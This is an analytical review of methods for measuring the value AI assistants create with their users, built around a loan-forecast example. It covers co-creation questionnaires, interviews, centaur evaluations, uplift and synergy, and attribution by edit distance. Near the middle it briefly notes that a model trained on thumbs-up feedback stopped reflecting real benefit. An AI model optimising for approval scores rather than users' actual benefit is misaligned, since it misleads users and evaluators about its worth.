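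Results like these are fragile with only 84 respondents, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also tested the shortened scale on the same answers they had used to choose which items to drop, which makes a good fit likely. Testing it on a new group of respondents would have been a harder test.

A bigger problem for measuring value is that all these checks compare answers with other answers. Five questions about how professional a loan forecast looks would probably get consistent answers, but those answers wouldn't show whether the shop could repay. For that, a researcher has to compare scores with something outside the questionnaire, a check known as criterion validity. The defence contracts offered an unusually good criterion, because the suppliers' pay depended on how much equipment was available. Yet Ng and colleagues do not report whether bases or months with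 higher scores also had more aircraft ready to fly.

### What the scales ask

On the finished defence scale, staff report whether they and their counterparts have complementary skills, give each other "ample notice of planned changes", and cooperate in applying new ideas. They also report whether one side's way of giving information fits the other's way of receiving it, and whether they feel in control of decisions that affect their work. A high score indicates good conditions for working together. Ng and colleagues present the attributes as what an organisation needs to deliver value-in-use, so the scale does not measure how much value anyone received.

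The items on expectations come closest to capturing what went wrong with the loan. The owner expected a forecast of how the shop really trades, and the assistant produced one that assumed even monthly sales. Ng and colleagues defined congruence, based on their interviews, as a match between what one side expects and what the other side thinks it expects. But the items record only what each respondent believes, such as whether they are clear about what the other side is doing. The owner who did not know the accounts would have agreed strongly. To detect the mismatch, an evaluator would have to ask that owner what the forecast assumed about monthly sales, then check the answer against the draft.

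In *Measuring customer value co-creation behavior*, Tommasetti, Troisi and Vesci (2017) propose that a scale should cover eight customer activities: cerebral activities, cooperation, finding and collating information, combining complementary activities, changing habits, co-production, co-learning and connection. Their article covers only the first stage of building a scale, deciding what belongs in it. The list still helps show what a conversation record omits. An owner who fetched the sales ledger and asked the bookkeeper about last winter would have done two of the eight without typing anything to the assistant. But counting activities has the same weakness as counting edits.

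Ranjan and Read (2014), in *Value co-creation*, try to measure the benefit as well as the work. They divide co-creation into co-production and value-in-use. Co-production covers knowledge sharing, equity (roughly, whether the company shares control and treats the customer fairly) and interaction. Value-in-use covers experience, personalisation and the customer's relationship with the company. They build an index from these six elements and test it in a study of consumer satisfaction.

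The parts of an index make up the whole and need not agree, whereas the items in an ordinary scale should agree because the construct is supposed to cause the answers. A researcher can therefore drop a scale item that doesn't fit. Household wealth, for example, is more like an index. It includes savings and housing, and a statistician would count both even though some people with large houses have small savings. Value-in-use looks more like wealth than like a scale. If an evaluator asked shop owners whether the draft saved time, whether it read well and whether they could meet the repayments, the third answer might correlate poorly with the first two. Dropping items for consistency, as Ng and colleagues did, could then remove the one that mattered most. An index avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how much weight each part gets.

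### How unsettled the concept is

A company could score well on one of these instruments and badly on another, even though both are called measures of co-creation. Ranjan and Read found 149 papers on the subject, 79% of which considered only co-production or only value-in-use. They suggest that this may explain why earlier studies reached conflicting results. For example, one researcher may have counted the suggestions customers made while another asked whether customers were better off.

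Ng and colleagues deliberately use one word for both. They argue that nobody can tell the two apart when a service is produced and used in the same interactions. That may be true of an air base, where maintenance and flying go on together every day, but it is less true of the loan application, which the owner helped write in one evening and then lived with for months.

Makkonen, Aspara and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptual fragmentation in marketing science*, examined the problem on a much larger scale. They collected articles published from 2004 to 2019 that drew on Vargo and Lusch, left out those by Vargo or Lusch themselves, and kept 2,960 that mentioned value co-creation in some form. Two trained coders read each article independently and gave it a score:

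- 0 if its use of the concept was unclear
- 1 if it covered only collaboration on the value proposition
- 2 if it covered only how people determine value-in-use
- 3 if it covered both

The coders agreed on 87% of their decisions on average, and the lead author settled the rest.

Over the whole period, 34.2% of the articles covered both dimensions, 41.7% covered one, and 24.1% were unclear. Much of the vagueness came from the 42% of articles that mentioned co-creation only in passing. Among those that made it their central subject, 60% covered both. Articles in higher-ranked journals scored slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.053, although the running text gives it as −0.56, apparently by mistake. The number of paragraphs about co-creation did not predict a higher score once Makkonen and colleagues controlled for how central the concept was to the article.

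Makkonen and colleagues conclude that the field has been converging. The share of articles covering both dimensions rose from 27.6% in 2007 to 40.0% in 2019, while the unclear share fell from 41.4% to 16.6%. This comparison depends on the starting year, because they found only 29 articles from 2007, and nine of the 20 from 2006 covered both. But the trend also holds from 2010, the first year with more than 100 articles, when 29.4% covered both and 31.2% were unclear. So the improvement is probably real, though 60% of articles in 2019 still did not clearly cover both dimensions.

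The agreement is also narrower than "convergence" suggests, because an article earns the top score for discussing both dimensions, whichever school's account of them it follows. Two authors could each score 3 while disagreeing about whether a company co-creates value after the customer has gone home. The articles stop in 2019, so the findings describe the field before researchers had to decide whether a chatbot counts as a party to co-creation.

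### What people say in interviews

Interviews don't require a settled definition, because the researcher can ask people what happened and define the terms later. They can also reveal causes that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. In the defence study, the supplier asked the army to have four people carry a piece of equipment instead of two, and damage fell substantially. This small change in how the customer used the equipment made it more available and cheaper to support, with no change to the equipment itself or the contract.

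Zhu, Li and Ye, in *How does information resource value of AI-generated content emerge?* (2026), interviewed 22 people who had used generative AI for about two years on average. They asked about text, images, code, audio and video, built up categories from the answers, and used them to describe value in four phases. In the first, value exposure, someone has a task they cannot do well enough alone and turns to AI, with expectations picked up from friends and the news. In value forming, the user judges whether the output is trustworthy, useful and easy to work with, often by comparing several versions. In value anchoring, the user compares that judgment with what they expected. In value realization, the user puts the material to use. Zhu and colleagues present the sequence as a theoretical proposition and say that phases may overlap, repeat or come in a different order.

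The third phase suggests that satisfaction scores partly reflect what users expected. Some participants held the AI to a fixed standard, while others adjusted their expectations as they went. One person who had expected little from AI-written code did not think badly of it when it performed poorly. If heavy publicity for a new version of an assistant raised expectations, its ratings could fall even though its users gained more than before.

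The last phase gives an evaluator more concrete evidence. Participants rejected outputs and asked for new ones, checked them against other sources, edited them, adopted all or part of them, or passed them on. Some stored material without knowing whether they would need it. One kept AI-written code in a folder and reused it in later projects, and another absorbed stock phrases for an English exam until the phrases felt like their own. A thumbs-up button would record all of this as approval. The second shop owner adopted the forecast after a first reading, without checking it.

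A participant who worked in university administration explained why people skip that step. This person said the AI's code was usable, but "I can't really tell if it's good or not". More checking would not have helped much without more knowledge of programming. The shop owner had the same difficulty, which limited what either could report in an interview soon after using the AI.

The researchers had looked for early adopters, and ten of the 22 participants developed or researched AI for a living. Such people make good interviewees because they can describe their habits in detail, but those habits may be rare, so the interviews are no basis for estimating how many ordinary users check an answer before relying on it.

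Interviewees also speculate about uses they have not tried. For *Exploring value co-creation and co-destruction between consumers & generative artificial intelligence*, Bui, Filimonau and Sezerel (2025) interviewed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the UK and Turkey about using it for travel. The interviewees valued help with planning and the time it saved, and complained of mistakes, shallow answers and out-of-date information. The researchers also identified a role for ChatGPT as a companion during the trip. Of the three quotations they print in support, one comes from a traveller who had found it handy for questions while away. The other two come from people who thought it could be used for translation or directions but had not used it for either on a trip. The researchers tested the idea in a survey and found no significant link between companionship and co-creation.

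### What surveys add

Bui and colleagues ran that survey online in May 2024. They discarded the answers of 28 people who failed attention checks, such as a statement that ChatGPT can cook breakfast, and kept 382. All 382 had used ChatGPT, but only 144 had used it for travel, so the other 238 (62%) were rating a kind of help they had never received.

Three items measured co-creation on a scale from 1 to 7. They covered whether people were excited to develop a travel plan jointly with ChatGPT, whether they were "willing to spend effort and time" on this, and whether they believed it made their journey better organised. The three items on co-destruction covered whether working with ChatGPT might complicate a plan, fail to produce a comprehensive one, or lead to a trip that did not go as intended. These are reasonable questions about people's attitudes, but they don't measure what happened on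 a trip.

The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which estimates many relationships between constructs at once. It gives the strength of each link as a standardised coefficient, where 0 means no link after accounting for the others. Help with planning (0.57) and time saved (0.42) were linked to higher co-creation scores, while limited knowledge (0.42) and inaccuracy (0.20) were linked to higher co-destruction scores. Co-creation was strongly linked to people's intention to use and recommend ChatGPT (0.80), and co-destruction had a weaker, negative link to it (−0.23).

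Bui and colleagues infer from this pattern that the perceived benefits of using AI for travel outweigh its shortcomings. The coefficients can't support that conclusion, because they measure how closely two sets of answers move together across people, not how much anyone gains or loses. Part of the strong link with intentions also comes from the wording, since someone who says they are willing to work with ChatGPT on travel planning has nearly said that they intend to use it for travel.

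The survey also doesn't establish that using ChatGPT more often makes travellers more willing to co-create. Frequent users had higher co-creation scores, and Bui and colleagues interpret this as an effect of use, but it is at least as plausible that people who enjoy working with ChatGPT use it more. Everyone also answered all the questions in one sitting, so an enthusiastic mood could have raised several scores together. The researchers tested for this and found that a single common factor accounted for 30% of the variation, below the usual 50% threshold. That rules out an extreme version of the problem but not a moderate one.

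Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) address some of these weaknesses with experiments in *How Perceived Fit Shapes Value Co-Creation and Co-Destruction in Intelligent Customer Service*. They asked people to imagine that they had bought a faulty coat through a livestream and wanted to return it. They randomly assigned each person to read about an automated service that either understood the request and solved the problem or misunderstood it and made things more complicated. The first experiment had 256 participants and the second had 328.

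In the first experiment, people who had read about the good service averaged 5.51 out of 7 for co-creation, against 2.89 for the others. For co-destruction, the averages were 2.47 and 4.96. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the stories must have caused the difference in answers, but those answers were about how people expected to feel and act. Wang and colleagues treat co-creation as satisfaction, intention to keep using the service and willingness to recommend it, and co-destruction as frustration, complaints and giving up. It is unsurprising that people expected to be less satisfied with a service that failed. The coat return was hypothetical, so the experiments could not show whether anyone would have got their money back.

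Wang and colleagues also measured mental effort, sense of control and trust in the system. People who reported less mental effort gave lower co-destruction scores, but they gave higher co-creation scores only when they also trusted the system more. Making a service easier to use might therefore reduce complaints without making people value it, unless the ease also persuades them that the service is competent. The researchers point out that the experiment cannot confirm this order of events, because each person answered all of these questions after reading the same story.

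Bui and colleagues found no significant link between effort and co-destruction. By effort, Wang and colleagues seem to mean the strain of dealing with a service, while Bui and colleagues seem to mean largely the care that goes into asking good questions. Bui and colleagues even count a willingness to spend effort as a good sign in their co-creation scale. An assistant that asked the shop owner which months the money came in would have required a little more effort but been worth much more. A questionnaire that measures only how much effort a conversation took can't distinguish the effort of answering a useful question from the effort of repeating a request three times.

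The experiments also bear on whether gains and losses need separate scales, since a correlation near −1 between them could make a second scale redundant. In the second experiment, co-creation and co-destruction scores had a correlation of −0.816, partly because half the participants had read a story in which everything went well and half a story in which it went badly. The story explained 69% of the variation in co-creation scores and 50% of the variation in co-destruction scores. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.58 among people who had read the same story. In the travel survey, where nobody read a story, it was −0.25. People evidently can expect an assistant to be useful and also to cause trouble.

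Before participants in the second experiment read anything, Wang and colleagues asked them how confident they were with digital services. Compared with the bad service, the good one raised the sense of control by about 1.5 points among the less confident participants and about 3.4 points among the most confident. But confidence with technology may not be the most useful thing to ask about, because the second shop owner could have been entirely at ease with the assistant and still unable to read a cash forecast.

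### What an evaluator could use

The interview methods are ready to use. An evaluator could talk to a few dozen users some weeks after they received an answer and ask whether they checked it, changed it, used it or threw it away, and what happened next. The evaluator could start with the behaviours that Zhu and colleagues describe, and users can often show the version they finally sent to support their account. The interviews would reveal kinds of failure that no rater had thought of, but not how common each one is. The evaluator would also need to include people who don't work in technology.

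Studies of AI assistants can also borrow several features of the questionnaires now. With almost no extra effort, they can ask about benefits and harms separately, include attention checks, and measure what people know about the task before they begin. Random assignment would be far more valuable with real tasks than with imagined ones. If Wang and colleagues had studied people with real refunds to claim, they could have recorded who got one and how long it took, then compared those results with the scores.

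The scales need more work before anyone reports a total as the value an assistant creates. Ng and colleagues wrote theirs for staff in two organisations, and many of the items do not carry over to assistants, such as the one about storing equipment in a way that suits the customer. Items about notice, shared understanding and control could be reworded, but researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure with people who use assistants. They would also need to check that different users read the items in the same way. An experienced bookkeeper who rates a forecast 6 out of 7 for reliability is judging the figures, but someone who can't read the forecast may give it the same 6 only because the page looks tidy.

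None of these studies checked its scores against an independently measured benefit. Suppose 300 shop owners filled in a questionnaire a week after using an assistant for a loan application, and researchers recorded five months later which of them had kept up their repayments. If the scores predicted repayment better than a single question about satisfaction did, later evaluations could use the questionnaire as an early indication of a new model's value. The researchers would still have to repeat the repayment check from time to time, especially after a company began training its assistant to raise the score. OpenAI's thumbs-up data also looked like a reasonable sign of benefit until the company trained a model on it.

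## Do people do better when the assistant scores better?

Researchers can avoid the main weakness of the questionnaires by giving people a task that has a right answer. They can have some participants work alone and others use an assistant, then count how many in each group get it right. If they also give the task to the assistant by itself, they can check whether users do better when the assistant scores better.

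### Uplift and synergy

Suppose a person working alone scores 40 out of 100 on a set of tasks, an assistant alone scores 60, and the two together score 80. Uplift, the gain over what the person would have scored without the assistant, is 40 points. Synergy, the gain over the higher of the two solo scores (here the assistant's), is 20 points.

If the pair scores only 50, uplift is still 10, but synergy is −10. The person did better with the assistant than without it, but would have scored higher by copying its answers. A study that never tested the assistant alone could measure the uplift but not the synergy.

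Uplift is the more useful figure for someone who has to do the job anyway and is deciding whether to use an assistant. It is also closer to value-in-use, because it measures what the person gains. Synergy matters more to someone deciding whether the job needs a person at all. Negative synergy is not the same as value co-destruction, since the person in the second example is still ten points better off with the assistant.

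### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want more "centaur evaluations", benchmarks that test a person and an AI working together. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think that testing models without people steers developers towards replacing people.

The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three things every centaur evaluation must specify. The first is the human, meaning who takes part and what training they may have. The second is the interface, which determines what the person and the model can each see and do. The third is the scoring rule, including any limit on time or tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. For the loan application, an evaluator might recruit shop owners who keep their own books, give them a chat window and their sales ledger,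 and score the forecast they have after half an hour.

The Lab summarises the results with a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on capital and labour. For a given model i,

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the model's budget of tokens or computing power, L is minutes of human time, and Y is the score. An evaluator should report three baselines: the person alone, fᵢ(0, L), the model alone, fᵢ(K, 0), and the pair, fᵢ(K, L). Uplift and synergy follow directly:

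uplift = fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(0, L)

synergy = fᵢ(K, L) − max[fᵢ(0, L), fᵢ(K, 0)]

The function also gives the marginal value of a minute of human time (∂fᵢ/∂L), which is how much the score changes if the person spends one more minute and the model's budget stays the same. Suppose the assistant scores 60 alone, and the pair scores 70 after ten minutes of the person's time and 74 after twenty. The first ten minutes add an average of one point per minute, and the next ten add 0.4. A busy owner might reasonably stop after ten minutes. The marginal value can also be negative if the person's edits make good paragraphs worse.

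This improves on a single score because it distinguishes an assistant that needs ten minutes of attention from one that needs an hour. But L counts ten minutes spent polishing an opening paragraph the same as ten spent checking the ledger. The function also has no term for the person's knowledge, so the two shop owners could have the same K and L and very different results. An evaluator would have to estimate the function separately for each kind of user.

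The Lab says it is still preparing its own centaur evaluations. It says such evaluations are scarce partly because human studies are expensive and machine-learning teams lack experience running them. Human studies are also harder to reproduce than automated tests.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested programming with 45 computer science students and recent graduates. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They produced a fully correct program in 17 of 90 attempts (18.9%) alone and 28 of 90 (31.1%) with the assistant. The assistant alone succeeded 0.67% of the time. Uplift and synergy are both 12.2 points because people alone did better than the assistant alone.

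The positive synergy is partly due to the choice of tasks. Luo and colleagues deliberately included vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They accepted a task template only if their baseline assistant solved at most 5% of its variants and each of the other models they tried solved at most 10%. They note that newer models may solve some of these tasks alone. The experiment shows that people and an assistant can together do things that neither does reliably alone, but it doesn't show how often such tasks come up at work.

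### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) added users to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers widely use to test language models. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with an assistant, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta. They earned $5 plus ten cents for every correct answer. Some had to try each of the nine questions themselves before chatting, while others went straight to the assistant. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user.

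Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average. Among people using the two models, the gap was 9 points for those who went straight to the assistant and 5 points for those who tried the question first. So people with the better-scoring assistant did better, but the gap between the two groups of users was only between a fifth and about a third of the gap between the models. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, so uplift was positive and synergy was negative, as in the example where the pair scored 50.

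A model's accuracy when working alone also poorly predicted how accurately users answered individual questions with its help. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, but would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if they had differed only by chance. The model's accuracy had an even lower correlation, about 0.26, with how much users improved over working alone.

The apparent gap between assistants and their users also depends partly on how researchers test the assistant alone. Some leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, and scores obtained that way differed from users' actual accuracy by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely, the average difference fell to 10 points.

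*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

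The task probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In ChatBench, a worker could type in the whole question and then pick one of four options. The people in the medical study had to decide which symptoms to mention and had no list of answers to choose from, as is the case for most people looking for medical advice.

In medicine, people with some training can gain a lot from an assistant. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students presumably knew which details of a case mattered. But the two studies also used different cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much the students' training helped.

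### Pooling the experiments

One experiment may get an unusual result because of its task or its participants. A meta-analysis combines many experiments, after converting their results to a common unit. The usual unit here is Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. If scores in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 20 points, an uplift of 10 would give a g of about 0.5, and a synergy of −10 would give about −0.5.

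*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images, rather than chat assistants. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23).

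Synergy was −0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The positive figure comes from only 34 results, and the true value could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with a lot of routine filling-in, which a machine can do. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

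The relative strength of the partners mattered even more. Synergy was 0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI alone was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the pair reached 69%, below the AI. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, and the pair reached 90%, above both. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, as the shop owner who kept the books did.

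Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because the same researchers have repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, pairs do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The earlier figures are close enough to these that the comparison doesn't show a change in either uplift or synergy.

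The synergy figure is less certain than the uplift figure. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also makes it a little too high, because the better score may be partly due to luck, though this probably isn't enough to explain the result. The uplift figure may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The agents could also have made mistakes. A model from a different company agreed with 90% of their decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers, but Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger and more independent checks.

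The 2026 analysis does find more synergy in experiments that divided the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different parts of a task. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes one such arrangement, learning to defer, in which a system identifies cases it is likely to get wrong and passes them to a person. Dividing the work is promising, but the evidence is only correlational. Experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests.

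Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. ChatBench's participants were crowdworkers paid small sums to answer assigned questions, so people with questions of their own might get more out of the same assistant.

In medicine, the pooled evidence is still too limited to support firm conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, but could combine only two for diagnostic accuracy. In the combined estimate, accuracy was 1.59 times as high with a model, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using a model did not always do better than the model.

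### Where the value is lost

A solo benchmark rests on the assumption that the user types the question more or less as written, the model answers, and the user accepts the answer. In ChatBench, only 34% of conversations went like this. The rest departed from this pattern at some step, and those steps show where a good model can end up giving a poor result.

In many conversations, the problem began with the user's request. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 solo attempts. In 64% of them, the model never gave the right answer (it gave a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%). In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question. Users often asked something related but different, or left out a fact needed to solve a mathematics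 problem, as the shop owner left out the Christmas trade. The researchers used another copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.

In the other 36% of those conversations, the right answer appeared on the screen but the user submitted a wrong one. This kind of loss was more common in the medical study. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. Users working with the models scored about 60 points lower than the models did alone, and about half of that gap arose after the model had given useful information. The models often suggested several conditions, some of them irrelevant, and users had to work out which ones fitted. A conversation record doesn't show whether the user misread the reply, disbelieved it or forgot part of it. These problems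 need different remedies, and to tell them apart a researcher would have to ask users soon afterwards what they thought the assistant had told them.

Specialists also neglect good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same scan may both react to the same faint shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but might make the second worse.

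The opposite error is to accept bad advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion. It measures a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that become right with the AI's help, and a misleading rate, the share of initially right ones that become wrong. Among the ChatBench workers who tried each question before using the assistant, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong.

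The study of physicians subtracts the misleading rate from the correction rate to get a net benefit, which for ChatBench would be 44 points. That figure can be deceptive, because it ignores how often the person was right to begin with. If p is the person's accuracy alone, then

accuracy with the assistant = p + 0.54(1 − p) − 0.10p

At these rates, someone who starts at 50% accuracy rises to 72%, but someone who starts at 90% falls to about 86%, because they have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. The assistant stops helping at a starting accuracy of about 84%. That threshold may be higher for real experts, who are probably harder to mislead than the average worker in the study. To find out whether an assistant helps experts, an evaluator needs to measure how often it corrects their wrong answers and how often it spoils their right ones.

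### Would stronger models close the gap?

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. A stronger model might ask for the missing fact, explain itself more clearly and give bad advice less often. If so, the gap between its solo score and its users' results should shrink.

But uplift and synergy can move in opposite directions. The assistant in the earlier example scores 60 alone and 50 with a user who would score 40 without it. Suppose a new version scores 90 alone and 55 with the same user. Uplift rises from 10 to 15, so the user gains more than before, but synergy falls from −10 to −35, so the user's involvement now lowers the score by much more. Someone could conclude from uplift alone that the gap was closing, or from synergy alone that the new version had made things worse.

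There is good evidence that people can gain a lot from recent models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on computer-based biology problems, some with several leading models and some without. Those with the models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores. These results are far better than the medical study's with older models, but the beginners also had extended time with the models and did a different kind of task.

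Results have been less encouraging for work away from the computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Beginners with language models found it easier to start their tasks and got further through the procedures, but they were no more likely to finish in the time allowed. Some barely used the models, even after four hours of training. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to a beginner, who may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. They also accept that more practised users might have gained more.

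The evidence that people add less to stronger models is more consistent. In the computer-based biology study, the models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them. ChatBench shows the same tendency between two models from the same period. Adding a user to GPT-4o lowered accuracy on 57% of questions and raised it on 15%. With the weaker Llama, which made more mistakes for users to catch, adding a user lowered accuracy on 39% of questions and raised it on 44%.

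*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested this with models of increasing strength on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The weaker models' unedited work received grades of about 3.3 to 3.7, and participants improved it to about 4.3. Even these models did better than the average participant working alone, so the improvement was positive synergy of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 grade points. In the 2024 meta-analysis, by contrast, pairs generally did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. The strongest models earned grades of about 5 to 6 alone, and participants made their work worse. The paper concludes that better models did not lead to better finished work because people's changes brought it closer to their own level. If that holds elsewhere, a higher score for the assistant can leave the user no better off.

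People may also check less when they believe an assistant has improved. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models how misjudging an AI's progress changes the effort people put in. Suppose an old assistant makes 20 mistakes in a long report and a careful user catches half, leaving ten. Its successor makes only 12, but the user now skims the report and catches two. The assistant's score has gone up, but the finished report still has ten mistakes. The model describes how this could happen, but it can't show on its own how often people behave this way.

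These results don't show that the user can be left out. In the experiments, the assistant working alone received a complete question that somebody had already written, so its solo score includes that person's work. For requests like the shop owner's, the meaningful comparison is with an assistant that receives only what the user would have typed.

Developers can recover some of the lost value without a stronger model. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) at Google randomly assigned 802 American adults to different chatbots built on the same language model. One kind followed a set procedure of asking about the person's situation, explaining what to expect at an appointment and drawing up a list of questions for the clinician. The other kind had only minimal instructions. The researchers found that people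 benefited more from the structured version, which helped them work out what the model needed to know. They did not follow participants into their appointments, so they don't know whether those went better.

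## How much of the result came from the user?

A shop owner who gets a loan using a forecast prepared with an assistant might fairly wonder how much of the forecast was their own work. Trials that compare people with and without an assistant can't answer that, because they measure only how well each group did. An evaluator has to estimate contribution, the part of a joint result that came from the user or from the assistant.

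People have different reasons for asking how much of a result came from the user. A teacher or employer may have to decide how much credit someone deserves. A company may want to know whether its staff's skill still affects the result, and so whether training is worth paying for. The owner may want to know who really decided what the application asked for. Researchers have looked for evidence in the finished text, in the decisions behind it, and in the conversation where the goal took shape.

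### Tracing the text

The simplest method is to compare the assistant's draft with the version the user sends. Levenshtein distance measures the difference as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a figure between 0 and 1 for how much of the text the user changed.

When the owner who kept the books corrects a month's sales from £20,000 to £12,000, she replaces two characters, and correcting November or December to £60,000 replaces one. The year's sales corrections total 22 characters, less than 0.4% of a 6,000-character application. An owner who rewrote a 600-character opening paragraph and left the forecast alone could score up to 10%.

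Machine translation researchers ran into this problem long before chat assistants. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a small correction to a translation can take careful judgment, while a large one can be mostly mechanical.

Edit distance also needs a draft to start from, but many users read an answer and then write their own text. In *Precision Proactivity* (2025, first released as *Evaluations at Work*), Lepine, Kim and colleagues instead looked for traces of the conversation in the finished document. They gave 34 finance and accounting professionals up to ten hours to value, with ChatGPT's help, a fictitious tyre maker considering a merger. They divided the job into 116 subtasks, asked 93 experienced people to review the list, and marked by hand which subtasks each message dealt with. Seven graders, with an average of about 17 years'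 experience, then rated the work on each subtask.

To estimate how much of ChatGPT's content each person had used, the researchers split the conversation and the report into overlapping passages of 20, 50 and 100 words and used a language model to rate how close in meaning the passages were. They also counted the words that appeared in both, and the figures, since two people are much less likely to arrive at the same unusual figure by chance than at the same word. They combined the three measures into one usage score.

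Each extra unit of usage was associated with 1.34 times the odds of a higher quality rating. For subtasks that came up in the conversation, the average was 1.65, but people differed widely. The figure was about 3.3 for someone one standard deviation above the average and 0.82 for someone one standard deviation below it. The second person's work tended to get slightly worse ratings the more of ChatGPT's content it contained. These figures don't show that using the content caused the better ratings, because people probably also used more of an answer when it was good.

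Lepine and colleagues also estimated how far each newly mentioned subtask was from what the person already had in mind. They counted the steps, on a chart of the whole job, to the nearest subtask in the person's working knowledge. To track that knowledge, they gave each message one unit of attention, split it equally among the subtasks mentioned, and added a subtask once its total reached 0.25. A message about two subtasks therefore adds both at once, but a message that mentions eight adds none of them until a later message returns to them. Each extra step was associated with about 21% lower odds of a higher rating, even after accounting for usage.

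The threshold of 0.25 comes from laboratory work on short-term memory, and the researchers could not check what participants had taken in. Still, their later analysis of the same 34 people suggests a similar conclusion. The strongest predictor of falling quality was ChatGPT moving the conversation to a different subtask. Part of a user's contribution may therefore be keeping the conversation on track, which can't be traced in the text of the report.

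### Counting more than words

Some work involves decisions that a comparison of texts would miss altogether. Audio description is a spoken account of what happens on screen, for blind and low-vision viewers. A describer decides what to say, when to say it, whether to pause the video for it, and whose voice to use. Do and colleagues built the Multi-Dimensional Contribution Index to cover all four decisions. For each clip of narration that survives from an AI draft, they calculate a retention score:

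R = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

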